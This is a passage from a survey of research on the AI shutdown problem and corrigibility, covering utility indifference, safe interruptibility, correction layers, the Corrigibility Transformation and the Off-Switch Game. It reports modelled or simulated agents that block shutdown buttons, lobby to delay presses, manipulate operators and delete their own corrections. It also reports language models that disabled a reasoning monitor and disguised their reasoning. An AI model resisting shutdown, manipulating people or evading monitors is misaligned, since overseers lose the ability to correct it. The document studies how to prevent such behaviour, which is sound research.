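Armstrong and O'Rourke look for ways to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving it a reason to manipulate that event. Their example is a robot at a concert venue. At the door, the robot can give a visitor a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse one, or ask for identification. Half the visitors are adults, and two-thirds of all visitors look like the age group they belong to. People check 1% of visitors, correct any mistake and penalize the robot 1 point. The robot also loses 1 point each time it asks for identification. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without.

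Each job gives the robot the right incentives on its own, but combining them leads it to hand everyone a wristband, because that earns an average of 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 for giving wristbands only to visitors who look old enough. The wristband corresponds to the shutdown button. It is supposed to control what the robot does later, but the robot can control who gets one.

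One solution, the policy counterfactual, replaces the real event with an imagined one. The robot's reward for serving drinks depends on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for identification. The robot's actual behavior can't change the answer, so it goes back to giving wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes are adults.

The method suits wristbands better than shutdown buttons. An agent built this way would respond to whether people would have pressed the button if the agent had followed some default policy, such as doing nothing. If people press the button because the agent has done something harmful, they wouldn't have pressed it under the default policy, so the agent has no incentive to shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke themselves say the method is not useful where people want the real event to control the agent.

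Armstrong and O'Rourke's causal counterfactual keeps the agent under the shutdown button's control. A hidden random device could override the button in 1% of cases, holding it down in half of them and up in the other half. The agent receives the shutdown utility U_S only when the device holds the button down, and the normal utility U_N only when the device holds it up. It can't influence the device or tell whether the device or a person pressed the button. After any press, it can earn a reward only by doing well on U_S, so it shuts down. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove more generally that the agent maximizes the reward that goes with a press once a press is certain, and the other reward once it is certain that there will be no press.

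Before the button is pressed, this agent behaves like a causally indifferent one. An arm that presses the button on tails does not help it, because the device overrides the arm in every case that counts toward the agent's decision. The agent also has a reason to prepare for shutdown, because those cases include a forced press.

A third method, called seamless transition, is closer to the original f. When the agent switches reward functions, it receives a one-off payment equal to what it could still have earned under the old function, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. The agent acts optimally for the old function until the switch, and for the new one afterwards. If the programmers calculated this payment after the coin had landed tails, they would find nothing to compensate, so the arm would bring no benefit. But the payment also cancels any benefit from preparing for the new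 function in advance, so this method has the same problem with successors as the 2015 design. It is also unstable, because the agent would not expect to lose any reward by deleting the correction.

### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, by Wentworth and Lorell, uses the same two interventions but gives each to a separate subagent instead of adding the results together. One subagent maximizes U_N as if something outside the world were going to hold the button up, and the other maximizes U_S as if something were going to push it down. Both must agree on each action, or the agent takes a default action.

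Each subagent is certain that the button will end up in its favour, so each agrees that whichever is right takes full control. The agent then pursues U_S after a press and U_N without one. Before the press, the veto protects the ability to shut down, because the shutdown subagent won't accept software that leaves the machinery running if the default action is better by U_S. The interventions also stop the agent from managing the news, because neither subagent expects an arm to affect the button. Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of their claim that the agent won't manipulate the button in any other way, for instance as a result of bets with outside agents.

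The fifth desideratum changes again here, because the agent maximizes U_N only within the limits of a bargain. How useful the agent is depends on the default action. Wentworth and Lorell consider "do nothing" the obvious choice, but if doing nothing best satisfies U_S, the shutdown subagent will veto everything else and the agent will never do any work. They want to give the U_N subagent most of the bargaining power. A commenter doubted this is possible, because a subagent with a real veto can threaten to use it until it gets an equal share.

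Another commenter raised the problem of investment. Suppose an action loses 1 unit now and gains 10 at every later step. People would want the agent to take it if an early shutdown was unlikely, but the shutdown subagent is sure that the later steps will never come and may veto it. A reply correctly noted that U_S need not count output at all, which would remove the subagent's reason to object. But a U_S that ignores output also gives the agent no reason to save its work. The designers still have to decide which losses before a shutdown should count, because the do-operator doesn't determine this.

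The proposal depends on the interventions, as a version without them shows. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, the two subagents choose the action that maximizes the expected product of their utilities, a standard solution to bargaining problems. In the running example, let U_N be output, and let U_S be 1 if the agent shuts down after a press, 0 if it disobeys, and 1 if there is no press. The expected product is then 3 for leaving the button alone and 3.3 for blocking it, the same numbers as for an ordinary output maximizer, so the agent blocks the button. A different value of U_S without a press could balance the two cases, but only in the way that the right constant did in the original problem. The post doesn't claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell, whose subagents each assume a fixed state of the button.

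### What the causal repairs leave unsolved

An agent that imagines an outside force holding its button up must also consider how people would react. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* describes a case in which people try to press the button, find that it won't go down, and use bombs instead. The agent would lose a great deal to those bombs in the world where U_N counts, so it prefers a policy that stops people from using them, perhaps by psychological manipulation. The programmers could tell people not to use bombs when the button fails, but the post calls this brittle and unrealistic. It attributes the problem to the agent ignoring the ordinary cases, in which the button works and its state reflects what people intend.

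A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal pointed out that the same neglect would lead the agent to bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether people press it, and to lose money to anyone who knew better. Whether this counts against an agent depends on the usefulness condition. Wentworth replied that it was not necessarily a fatal flaw, since he expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways, but that he would like to avoid it. He suggested adding a subagent with accurate beliefs to correct the odds, though he didn't know whether this would give the agent a reason to influence the button. Another commenter argued that a solution should not make the agent less capable by having it act on false beliefs.

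These methods also don't protect people from side effects. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agent would not particularly care if its actions happened to kill its operators. Carey and Everitt give a milder example in which both utility indifference and causal indifference fail. A person is equally likely to want the agent shut down or not, and asks for shutdown exactly when they want it, unless the agent manipulates them. Manipulation itself earns the agent a small extra reward, so the agent manipulates the person even though it is indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. It then obeys whatever request it receives, but the person sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that they want. Their expected utility is therefore −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had simply shut down.

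## 2016 to 2025: the same standard for agents that learn and act over many steps

The 2015 agent acts twice and knows from the start how likely each outcome is. Most agents act many more times and must learn by trial and error what their actions do. Under the standard of Theorem 5, an agent must perform as if shutdown could never occur. Three later proposals apply this standard to longer-running agents. Safe interruptibility requires the agent to reach the standard eventually. Holtman's correction layer requires the agent to meet it at every step before the button is pressed, and *Corrigibility Transformation* requires the agent to meet it until the first request for a change.

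### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting and 1 for bringing in a box, because the boxes outside matter more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets nothing for the trip. A trip therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, which gives the robot an unintended reason to stay inside. This happens because the robot treats people's interventions as part of its task. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classes the problem of keeping an agent from learning to avoid interruptions as a subproblem of corrigibility.

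Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. A function I gives the probability that a situation calls for an interruption. The interruption policy, π_INT, determines what the agent does during one, such as stepping back from a cliff. A number θ gives the chance that a call for an interruption takes effect. If the agent's own policy is π, it takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

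θI(*s*) × π_INT(*a* | *s*) + (1 − θI(*s*)) × π(*a* | *s*)

The agent is safely interruptible if π approaches optimal behaviour for the uninterrupted task, even though people keep interrupting the agent while it learns. This must hold for every I and every π_INT, on some schedule that raises θ to 1. At each point in the agent's actual history, there is a gap between what π would earn from then on without further interruptions and what the best policy would earn under the same condition. This gap must shrink to zero. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrink to zero.

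This condition covers both usefulness and shutdown behaviour. An agent that has learned to act as if it will never be interrupted has no reason to give up reward to avoid interruption.

Maximizing the reward that the agent actually receives can violate the condition permanently. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states. In the first, the agent can stay put and earn 0.9 per step, or earn 1 by moving to the second. There it can earn another 1, unless an interruption makes it take an action that earns 0. If each step's reward counts half as much as the previous one's, staying put is worth 1.8 in total. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but less than 1.75 if they take effect at least half the time. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays put and always falls at least 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum.

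### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward *r* that the agent has just received and the value of the next state *s′*, discounted by a factor γ:

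Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest Q(*s′*, *a′*) for any action *a′*)

Sarsa: *r* + γ × Q(*s′*, *a′*), where *a′* is the action the agent actually takes next

An interruption can change the agent's next action, but not which action has the highest estimate. Suppose the agent in the running example repeats the same job, and an early shutdown is an interruption that stops work at 2 units. Ignoring discounting, Q-learning values the moment of interruption as if the agent will take the best action available, which is to carry on. Its estimates approach 4 for leaving the button alone and 3.5 for blocking it, so the agent leaves the button alone. Sarsa's estimates include the interruptions, so they approach 3 for leaving the button alone and 3.3 for blocking it, and the agent learns to block it.

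A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa draws *a′* from the agent's own policy, even when an interruption makes the agent take a different action. Its estimates then converge to the same values as without interruptions.

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A permanently switched-off agent can't do that, so the theorems cover pauses and overrides after which the agent resumes work, but not a final shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong also modify an idealized, uncomputable agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment, and prove that the modified agent meets the weaker version of the condition. They leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safe in this way, and name policy search, which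 looks for a good policy directly, as an unclear case.

### What a condition on the limit leaves out

Safe interruptibility constrains an agent's performance only in the limit. An agent could do no useful work for its first million steps and still satisfy the condition, as long as it performed well in the end. The definition also makes a new comparison at every step, so if the agent has ruined most of a job, it is compared with the best that any policy could do with what remains.

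Obedience is also guaranteed only in the limit. The probability that a call for an interruption takes effect, θ, starts below 1 because an agent that was always interrupted when people called for it might never try its own actions in those situations, and so couldn't learn their value. For the idealized agent, Orseau and Armstrong use θ = 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1), where *t* is the number of steps. After a million steps, about 7% of calls for an interruption would still have no effect. They ask whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee of convergence. The gradual increase matters only while the agent is learning, since a policy that is already optimal for the uninterrupted task is safely interruptible for any θ.

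The problem of managing the news does not return here, because the learned values do not depend on the condition that no interruption occurs. In the example with the coin and the mechanical arm, Q-learning would still count the tails cases at 0, so it would value both watching and building the arm at 5. A cruder training method that deleted every run ending in a press would bring the problem back. Only the runs with heads would remain after the agent built the arm, so building it would appear to be worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

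An agent that has learned to ignore future interruptions does still neglect its successors. As in Theorem 6, it has no reason to give up even 0.01 units to make construction machinery stoppable. It won't prepare for its own interruptions either. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. People would want it to arrange its work so that the break did little damage, which Orseau and Armstrong say may require "a completely different solution".

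They also assume that the operator has given the agent a correct reward function, and address only how to stop interventions from distorting what it learns. In the 2015 paper, the main reason for a shutdown button was that the agent's goal might be wrong.

### Holtman's correction layer

Holtman requires normal performance at every step before the button press, not just in the limit. The agent in the simulated car factory already knows where each action will lead, so it has nothing to learn.

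Holtman restates the 2015 desiderata for an agent that earns a reward at each step, with one reward function, R_N, for normal operation and another, R_S, for after the button is pressed. The first and fifth desiderata become exact statements about behaviour. After a press, the agent must take the same action as an agent that maximizes R_S. Before a press, it must take the same action as one that maximizes R_N, apart from a correction described below. The agent's reward function is also part of the simulated world, where the agent or something else can alter it. In the 2015 model, nothing could alter it, and Holtman says this partly explains the finding that the agent had no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

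The correction layer makes a one-off addition to the agent's reward when someone presses the button:

f_c(*x*) = V(R_N, *x*) − V(R_S, *x*)

V(R_N, *x*) is the total discounted reward that an agent maximizing R_N could expect from the current state *x* onwards, and V(R_S, *x*) is the equivalent for R_S. The two terms correspond to the bonus and the penalty in the 2015 correction. That correction used expectations from before the press, conditional on whether the press happened, whereas Holtman's starts from the state the agent is in when the press comes.

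This removes the incentive to manage the news, for the same reason that calculating a seamless-transition payment after the coin has landed does. Holtman tested a similar gamble, in which the agent either doubled its car production for one step or produced nothing, and a mechanical arm pressed the button if it lost. With a correction based on the 2015 formula, the agent gambled at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30%. With f_c and an extra term described below, it refused at 30% and 40%, was indifferent at 50% and gambled at 60% and 70%, as the odds justify. The arm still pressed the button whenever the agent lost, which violates the third desideratum. Holtman proposes making such devices require more resources to build and letting the agent gamble without them.

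The simulations exposed another fault in the 2015 formula. The agent knew exactly when people would press the button, so at that moment "no press" had a probability of zero and the expectation given no press was undefined. When Holtman set undefined values to zero, the agent lobbied for a later press. With f_c, it didn't lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power Holtman compared. It built petrol cars for six steps, until people pressed the button, then switched to electric cars. Without a correction, it lobbied at every level, and at the two highest it delayed the press for the whole simulation.

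### Useless investments and the sixth desideratum

The agent invests badly because it acts like an R_N maximizer until the press. In one simulation, it could give up a step's production to double the output of its petrol line. It did so even on the last step before the press, so it never used the improvement. In another, it could upgrade the factory to build more than the usual 10 electric cars per step. It turned down upgrades to 15 and 20, although it was about to spend the rest of the simulation building electric cars. It accepted only upgrades to 25 or more, because 20 electric cars earned no more under R_N than the 10 petrol cars it was already building.

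The agent with f_c also failed to protect the equipment it would need after the press. A process was going to disable electric car production at step 10, and the agent could prevent this at step 3 by building one fewer car. The uncorrected agent did so, but the agent with f_c did not, and it produced nothing after step 10.

Holtman therefore adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent must maintain whatever it will need for minimally successful shutdown behaviour. A second correction, g_c, enforces this by subtracting 10,000 from the normal reward whenever an agent maximizing R_S could no longer earn at least 5 in total from the current state. The penalty doesn't depend on when the button press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. With g_c, the agent gave up the one car and kept its electric line working.

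The same term deals with some successors. The agent could build a second petrol line controlled by a subagent, and could choose, at the same price, whether the subagent would obey a stop signal or ignore it. The agent was indifferent between the two versions with f_c alone, but with g_c it built the stoppable one, because an unstoppable line would have kept producing petrol cars that R_S penalizes. Holtman also tried applying only 90% of f_c, so that the agent took some account of what would happen after the press. This agent also built the stoppable line, but it started lobbying again.

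In the construction example, a suitable threshold would lead the agent to accept 3.99 units instead of 4 and write the stoppable software. This doesn't contradict Theorem 6, because the agent now maximizes R_N with the penalty included rather than the original R_N. Holtman treats this difference as a permitted exception to the fifth desideratum. The penalty doesn't cover every subagent. If a subagent builds only petrol engines, R_S doesn't count them as cars, so none of Holtman's agents has an incentive to make that subagent stoppable. For such cases, Holtman has to rely on the assumption that capable agents will want to control their subagents.

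### What Holtman proves

The formal proof covers the first and fifth desiderata. It requires that the agent can always preserve its reward function without giving up any expected reward, that the value of a reward function doesn't depend on which agent uses it, and that the world doesn't react to which reward function the agent contains.

Whether the corrected agent meets the second and third desiderata depends on how its button is built. Like the 2015 agent, it will interfere with the button if doing so brings a side benefit. When pressing or disabling the button raised that step's production by 1%, the agent did one or the other. Holtman recommends building the button so that interfering with it always uses up resources.

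The proof also does not cover worlds that are hostile to the agent's reward function. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent petrol cars if it deletes f_c. The agent does so for 6 cars, then starts lobbying. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to 5,006 cars, but Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protection against remote dangers such as meteorites.

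If the world can react to the agent's reward function, f_c creates a new incentive. The correction subtracts the reward a pure R_S maximizer would receive, so the agent gains if such a maximizer would do badly. The agent can therefore build a device that sabotages electric car production if it detects a pure R_S maximizer. The device never goes off, because the real agent contains the full reward function, but building it increases the compensation. In the simulations, the agent built the device and often lobbied for an earlier button press. A revised correction calculates both terms with the agent's actual reward function in place, which removes this incentive and leaves only the requirement about preserving the reward function. Holtman points to later work in which an agent that satisfies all six desiderata still lobbies for other reasons.

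### Planning to refuse and then accepting

*Corrigibility Transformation* changes what the agent assumes when it plans, rather than compensating the agent when the button is pressed. The method covers any change to an agent's goal, including shutdown, if the request arrives through a channel the developers have designated.

The construction has three steps. The developers first let the agent refuse any request at no cost, so each action now includes a choice to accept or refuse. For each action, the agent then predicts how much reward it would collect under its original goal if it refused requests and kept pursuing that goal. The new reward for an action equals this prediction, whether the agent accepts or refuses, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

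R_C(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a* while refusing) + δ, if the agent accepts requests

R_C(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a* while refusing), if it refuses them

The transformed goal is myopic, but the reward for the current action includes a long-term prediction, so the agent still plans ahead. The agent receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own goal comes too late to increase that reward.

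In the running example, let δ be 0.1 and suppose that refusing a shutdown request lets the agent finish the job.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone, accept requests | 3 | 4.1 |
| Leave the button alone, refuse requests | 4 | 4 |
| Block the button, accept requests | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Block the button, refuse requests | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Under the original goal, an agent that can freely refuse shutdown requests has no reason to block the button, since it can get 4 by leaving the button alone and ignoring the requests. The bonus then makes accepting them the better choice. The agent therefore does the job without interfering and shuts down when someone asks.

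### Performance until the first request

The main theorem is that the transformation preserves performance, measured as expected reward under the original goal up to the first request. Until then, the transformed agent does exactly as well as an agent that has the original goal and can refuse requests. The theorem assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has, much as Holtman assumes that the world does not react to the agent's reward function. The paper suggests that if this assumption fails in practice, the transformed agent will probably benefit, because people cooperate more readily with agents they can correct.

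The paper's performance measure doesn't count output after a shutdown request. In the running example, the transformed agent produces 3 units on average, compared with 4 for an agent that refuses every request, so accepting shutdown reduces output. The paper can claim "no cost to performance" because its measure excludes this loss. Excluding it is reasonable if people stop the agent when they wouldn't want its further output.

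The incentive to manage the news does not return, because the prediction covers both heads and tails and assumes that the agent refuses any request. The agent therefore gains nothing by building an arm that presses the button after tails. Watching and building the arm both score 5, and if the arm uses up 4 units, building it scores 1. But if the arm uses no units, the agent is indifferent between the two, and the paper acknowledges that the transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing requests when doing so uses no units.

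Imagining a refusal creates another problem if people would respond to it by cutting the power. The agent's prediction would include that response, so the agent could gain by making it less likely. This resembles the earlier case of people who use bombs when the button won't go down. Cutting the power would count as a request through an undesignated channel, which the agent may resist.

The basic transformation has the same problem with successors as the 2015 design, because the agent's prediction assumes that no update takes effect. To meet the fourth desideratum along with the other four, the paper's extension adds a penalty for actions that create agents without corrigible goals. The penalty is larger than the whole range of action values under the original goal, so the agent will give up any amount of normal performance to avoid creating an incorrigible successor. The extension also lets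 the agent refuse updates to the agents it creates, so that corrigible ones seem no less useful to it.

The extended theorem again guarantees no loss of performance, but only as measured by a goal that already includes the penalty. Giving up 0.01 units of output for stoppable machinery therefore counts as no loss, and so would giving up 1,000. The extension also requires a list of the actions that create incorrigible agents. The paper leaves a full definition of such actions to future work and suggests that, for now, the list could consist of training neural networks on incorrigible goals.

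### Experiments with the transformation

Two experiments train small neural networks in grid worlds. In one, the agent has to cross two tiles to reach a target, and each tile has a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represents the designated shutdown channel and the other an undesignated one, and each has a button that disables it. The agent is meant to disable only the undesignated tile and accept shutdown at the other.

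In the other experiment, the agent earns a reward of 1 for every fruit it picks, ripe or unripe. If it picks an unripe fruit under supervision, there is a 90% chance of a signal that would replace its policy with one that picks only ripe fruit. The agent is meant to pick fruit the same way whether or not it is supervised, and to accept the signal.

The paper compares the transformation with ordinary training, with small and large rewards for accepting requests, and with an agent that cannot refuse them. The table gives the results as percentages, with both shutdown tiles active in the first experiment.

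| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Disabled the designated tile | Accepted new policy, fruit plentiful | Accepted new policy, fruit scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Small reward for accepting | 6 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9 | 11 | 96 | 74 |
| No ability to refuse | 0 | 63 | 30 | 65 |
| Transformation | 89 | 3 | 98 | 95 |

Since the shutdown signal came only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the maximum. A simple ban on refusal is not enough. In the first experiment, most of the agents that couldn't refuse disabled the designated tile instead. In the second, such agents learned to avoid supervised fruit and so became less useful, picking an average of 5.4 ripe fruits where fruit was plentiful, compared with 8.1 under ordinary training.

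The transformation also did well on usefulness. With the designated tile switched off from the start, the transformed agent reached the target in every run. In the fruit experiment, its choices were closest to those of an agent trained without any update signals. Agents trained with the large reward came almost as close, but they often ignored a ripe fruit next to them and went looking for a supervised one.

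A third experiment, in the paper's August 2026 version, gave three language models 64 programming tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. The instructions told them to cheat and warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. A prompt describing the transformed goal reduced this to 1%. Attempts to disguise their reasoning, most of them by one model, fell from 17% to almost zero. The models still cheated successfully 92% of the time, so they were as good as before at the goal they had been given.

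This is weaker evidence than the grid worlds. The prompt instructed the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so most of the drop could come from models following that instruction. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model trained on the transformed reward would behave the same way.

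## 2017 to 2025: usefulness measured by the benefit to the human

Most of the proposals so far score an agent by a goal that its programmers specified, and shutdown usually counts as a loss. Another approach scores the agent by the expected utility of the person it works for, so a shutdown that prevents harm counts as good performance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind this approach: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

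### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the idea as a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action worth U_a to the person. It can act immediately without asking the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. The person can judge the action but can't write down the utility function behind that judgement. The robot maximizes the person's utility, but has only a probability distribution over U_a.

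Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person always judges correctly. The robot's options are worth:

Act at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

Switch off: 0

Defer: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot defers because the person will stop the bad action and allow the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any beliefs the robot might have. With a person who always judges correctly, the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is the smaller of two amounts:

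E[U_a | U_a > 0] × P(U_a > 0), the gain over switching off

E[−U_a | U_a < 0] × P(U_a < 0), the gain over acting at once

Here the two amounts are 6 and 4, so the advantage is 4. Neither amount can be negative, and both are positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that was 99% sure the action was good would still defer, but it would expect to gain only 0.1 (9.9 instead of 9.8).

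The proof requires the person's decision to be linked to the value of the action. If the off switch worked at random and let the action through with probability *p*, deferring would be worth 2*p*, which is never more than the value of acting. The robot accepts shutdown because a person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the action is bad. It prefers acting to switching off until the person presses the switch, and then it prefers switching off. Thorstad also draws this contrast between unconditional and conditional preferences.

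### Why shutdown no longer costs performance

The running example comes out differently on this measure. Suppose people press the button early exactly when the last 2 units would be harmful, and each harmful unit is worth −1 to them. Leaving the button alone is still worth 3. Blocking it means that the agent completes a harmful job 40% of the time, for a value of 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5:

Block: (0.5 × 3.5) + (0.1 × 1.5) + (0.4 × −0.5) = 1.7

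Blocking still produces more units on average, but it leaves people worse off. Even if the last 2 units were merely worthless, blocking would be worth only 2.5.

The miniature impossibility result in the first section needed a choice in which blocking the button has the highest expected output. If usefulness is measured by the person's utility instead, no such choice arises, provided that people press the button only when they should and blocking brings no benefit of its own. The agent can then always take the best action without giving anything up to make a shutdown request less likely. The usefulness condition still requires the agent to maximize, with no exception for shutdown, but maximizing the person's utility no longer gives it a reason to interfere.

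### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person misjudges the action with probability *e*, whether it is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

| Chance of error | Act at once | Switch off | Defer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

Deferring is better than acting only when *e* is below 0.4. If the robot assigns the good outcome a probability *q* of at least 0.5, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*e*, so deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *q*. In this example, the robot defers exactly when it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

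Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard every refusal to defer as a fault. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a large red off switch. They also model a person who errs less often when more is at stake, and assume that the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

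σ² × (average responsiveness of the person to U_a) − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action as it gets better. A correction is a decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the benefit that would be lost if corrections came at random, so deferring is worthwhile only when the robot is uncertain enough and the person responsive enough to outweigh that loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

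Usefulness and obedience conflict again once the person errs too often. At an error rate of 0.5, a robot that defers gives up 1 unit of the person's utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Smitha Milli and colleagues' general version of this trade-off: when people aren't perfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that follows their literal instructions.

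Designers could make the robot defer more often by making it less sure of itself, but this can also reduce the value it produces. Suppose the person errs 45% of the time, and the designers make the robot believe that good and bad outcomes are equally likely. The robot defers because it expects 0.5 from deferring and 0 from acting. At the true odds, however, deferring is worth 1.5 and acting is worth 2. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Strengthening its incentive to defer beyond that point reduced the value, especially when the robot had more actions to choose from.

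They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If it had another source, it might disable its off switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself.

### Carey's objection: errors in the reward function or the prior

The 2017 theorem allows the robot to be uncertain about the person's preferences, but assumes that the programmers have described the possible preferences correctly. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* drops that assumption. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot and a person both pursue the person's reward but only the person knows what it is.

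In Carey's game, a hidden parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the system to assign the risky action a value of 54 instead of −50 when θ is 1. The faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. There is a 5% chance that the system is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other 95% of cases contribute at most 1.9, so the person loses on average.

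Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty system expects either 2 or 54 from carrying on and 0 from stopping, so nothing it could learn about θ would make it stop. A system with a hard-coded response to the instruction does better. The person can order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the system takes the risky one, for an average of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.9. But this works only if the system can't avoid the point where the person can shut it down. A large reward for shutting down fails because it makes the working system shut down too, and the person gets 0.

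Carey adds that a wrong prior (the system's initial probabilities) could cause the same problems. In the example with +10 and −10, suppose the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 99% when the true figure is 60%, and the person errs 2% of the time. The robot expects 9.8 from acting and 9.7 from deferring, so it acts. The person gets 2 on average, but would have got 5.8 if the robot had deferred. Even this overconfident robot would defer to a person who never erred, so the harm here requires both the wrong prior and some human error.

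Milli and colleagues proposed a way to detect such faults. The system obeys every order for a trial period, then defers permanently if its model predicted those orders poorly. In reply, Carey describes a system that can't tell two actions apart and always performs the worse one. The person appears to choose the same action every time, so the system's model seems perfect and the system keeps performing the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the system permanently ignores shutdown orders.

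Carey concludes that people need a shutdown mechanism most when some other part of the system has failed. He recommends a small module, simple enough to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and at least a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. This gives up the main attraction of the Off-Switch Game, which was that good shutdown behaviour followed from usefulness alone. If a faulty system maximizes its estimate of the person's utility, evading the module can again increase that estimate, so the designers need a separate condition to prevent evasion.

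### Neth's objection: misleading signals and unwelcome information

The theorem can fail even without a programming error. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an assistant, Rob, that is 90% sure its user, Alice, would like an expensive hotel. Rob believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects her preferences, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks.

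Neth drops the assumption that her answer is always accurate. Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Rob therefore books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. This threshold falls as Rob's confidence rises, so if there is any chance of a misleading answer, however small, Rob won't defer in some cases.

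Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to acquiring free information, which never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off on average. Neth shows that the comparison fails when answers can mislead, because an agent that defers must act on the answer as well as hear it. At an error rate of 2%, booking is still worth about 2.8 on average after Alice refuses, because a mistaken refusal loses her far more than a mistaken approval. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would book either way, so it has no reason to avoid the information or to obey her.

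One reply is that an agent with reasonable beliefs is right to overrule a person who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts this, but notes that the approach was supposed to spare programmers from specifying the right reward function. They would have to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. Hard-wiring the agent to believe that people never send misleading signals might prevent the problem, but would give it a poor model of human psychology and make it worse at many tasks.

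Neth's other objection applies even when the signals are accurate. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free information assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer not to learn something because the evidence might mislead them. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should allow for some chance that it will update incorrectly. If there is any such chance, there is some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. Designers could avoid building risk-sensitive agents, but Neth replies that many people are risk-sensitive and may want their AI systems to be too.

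These objections show that this definition of usefulness doesn't guarantee deference, but they don't refute the definition itself. Neth doubts that failures to defer would be rare in practice. Even one might matter a great deal if the agent was about to do something irreversible.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt also measure performance by the person's utility, but they don't expect shutdown behaviour to follow from maximizing it. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

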